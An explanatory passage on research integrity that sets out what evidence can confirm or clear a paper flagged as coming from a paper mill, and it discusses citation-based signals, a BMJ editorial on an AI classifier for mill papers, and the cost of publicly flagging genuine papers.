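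### Evidence that could confirm or clear a paper

The most convincing evidence that a paper came from a mill links it to a sale or to other papers. Examples are an advert selling authorship of the paper, or an image or unusual sequence error that also appears in an unrelated team's paper. An isolated reagent error is much weaker evidence.

A paper's references can add a little evidence to a flag. The Feet of Clay Detector finds papers that cite retracted work, and its author has commented on more than 1,700 of them to prompt readers to reassess them. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites an analysis by Lou and colleagues of 775,000 articles that cited retracted papers. Publishers had retracted 0.98% of the articles with one retracted reference and 9.58% of those with five. Most articles had therefore not been retracted even in the group with five, and many authors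 will have cited the work before anyone knew it was unsound. This evidence also overlaps with the flag, because papers on the same molecule tend to share both references and wording.

To clear a paper, the authors need to show that the work took place. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* points out that AI can generate realistic datasets that pass the usual statistical checks, so a spreadsheet of results is no longer enough. Records that someone else holds are harder to invent after the fact, such as an ethics committee's approval, a sequencing facility's files, a supplier's invoices or a dated thesis describing the same experiments. Original microscope files, stored samples and a conversation about why the authors chose each step would also help. None of this evidence depends on fluent English or a prestigious institution, but small laboratories may keep poorer records, and a missing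 file from ten years ago does not prove fraud.

A flagged paper that shows no problem after such a check should count as cleared, even though its score stays the same. An unflagged paper that shares its images with four unrelated papers needs investigating, whatever score the classifier gave its abstract.

*AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026), the BMJ editorial that accompanied the classifier, explains that mill papers are hard to detect partly because they are scattered across journals and readers usually examine them one at a time. An editor who receives one paper from a series has no way of noticing the others. Checking after publication depends on a few specialists, and some journals have little incentive to admit that they have published many fakes. A classifier can help with the problem of scattered papers because it compares every abstract with patterns learned from thousands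 of others.

They praise the study in measured terms, calling it "timely and necessary" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) and writing that large-scale detection "might be feasible". They also propose showing each journal's retraction counts and rates beside its impact indicators, and marking retractions and expressions of concern in researchers' online profiles. Both proposals would publicise action that a journal has already taken on a paper. Marking profiles with the classifier's flags instead would, based on the validation figures, publicly cast suspicion on between 21,000 and 108,000 genuine papers before anyone had examined them.
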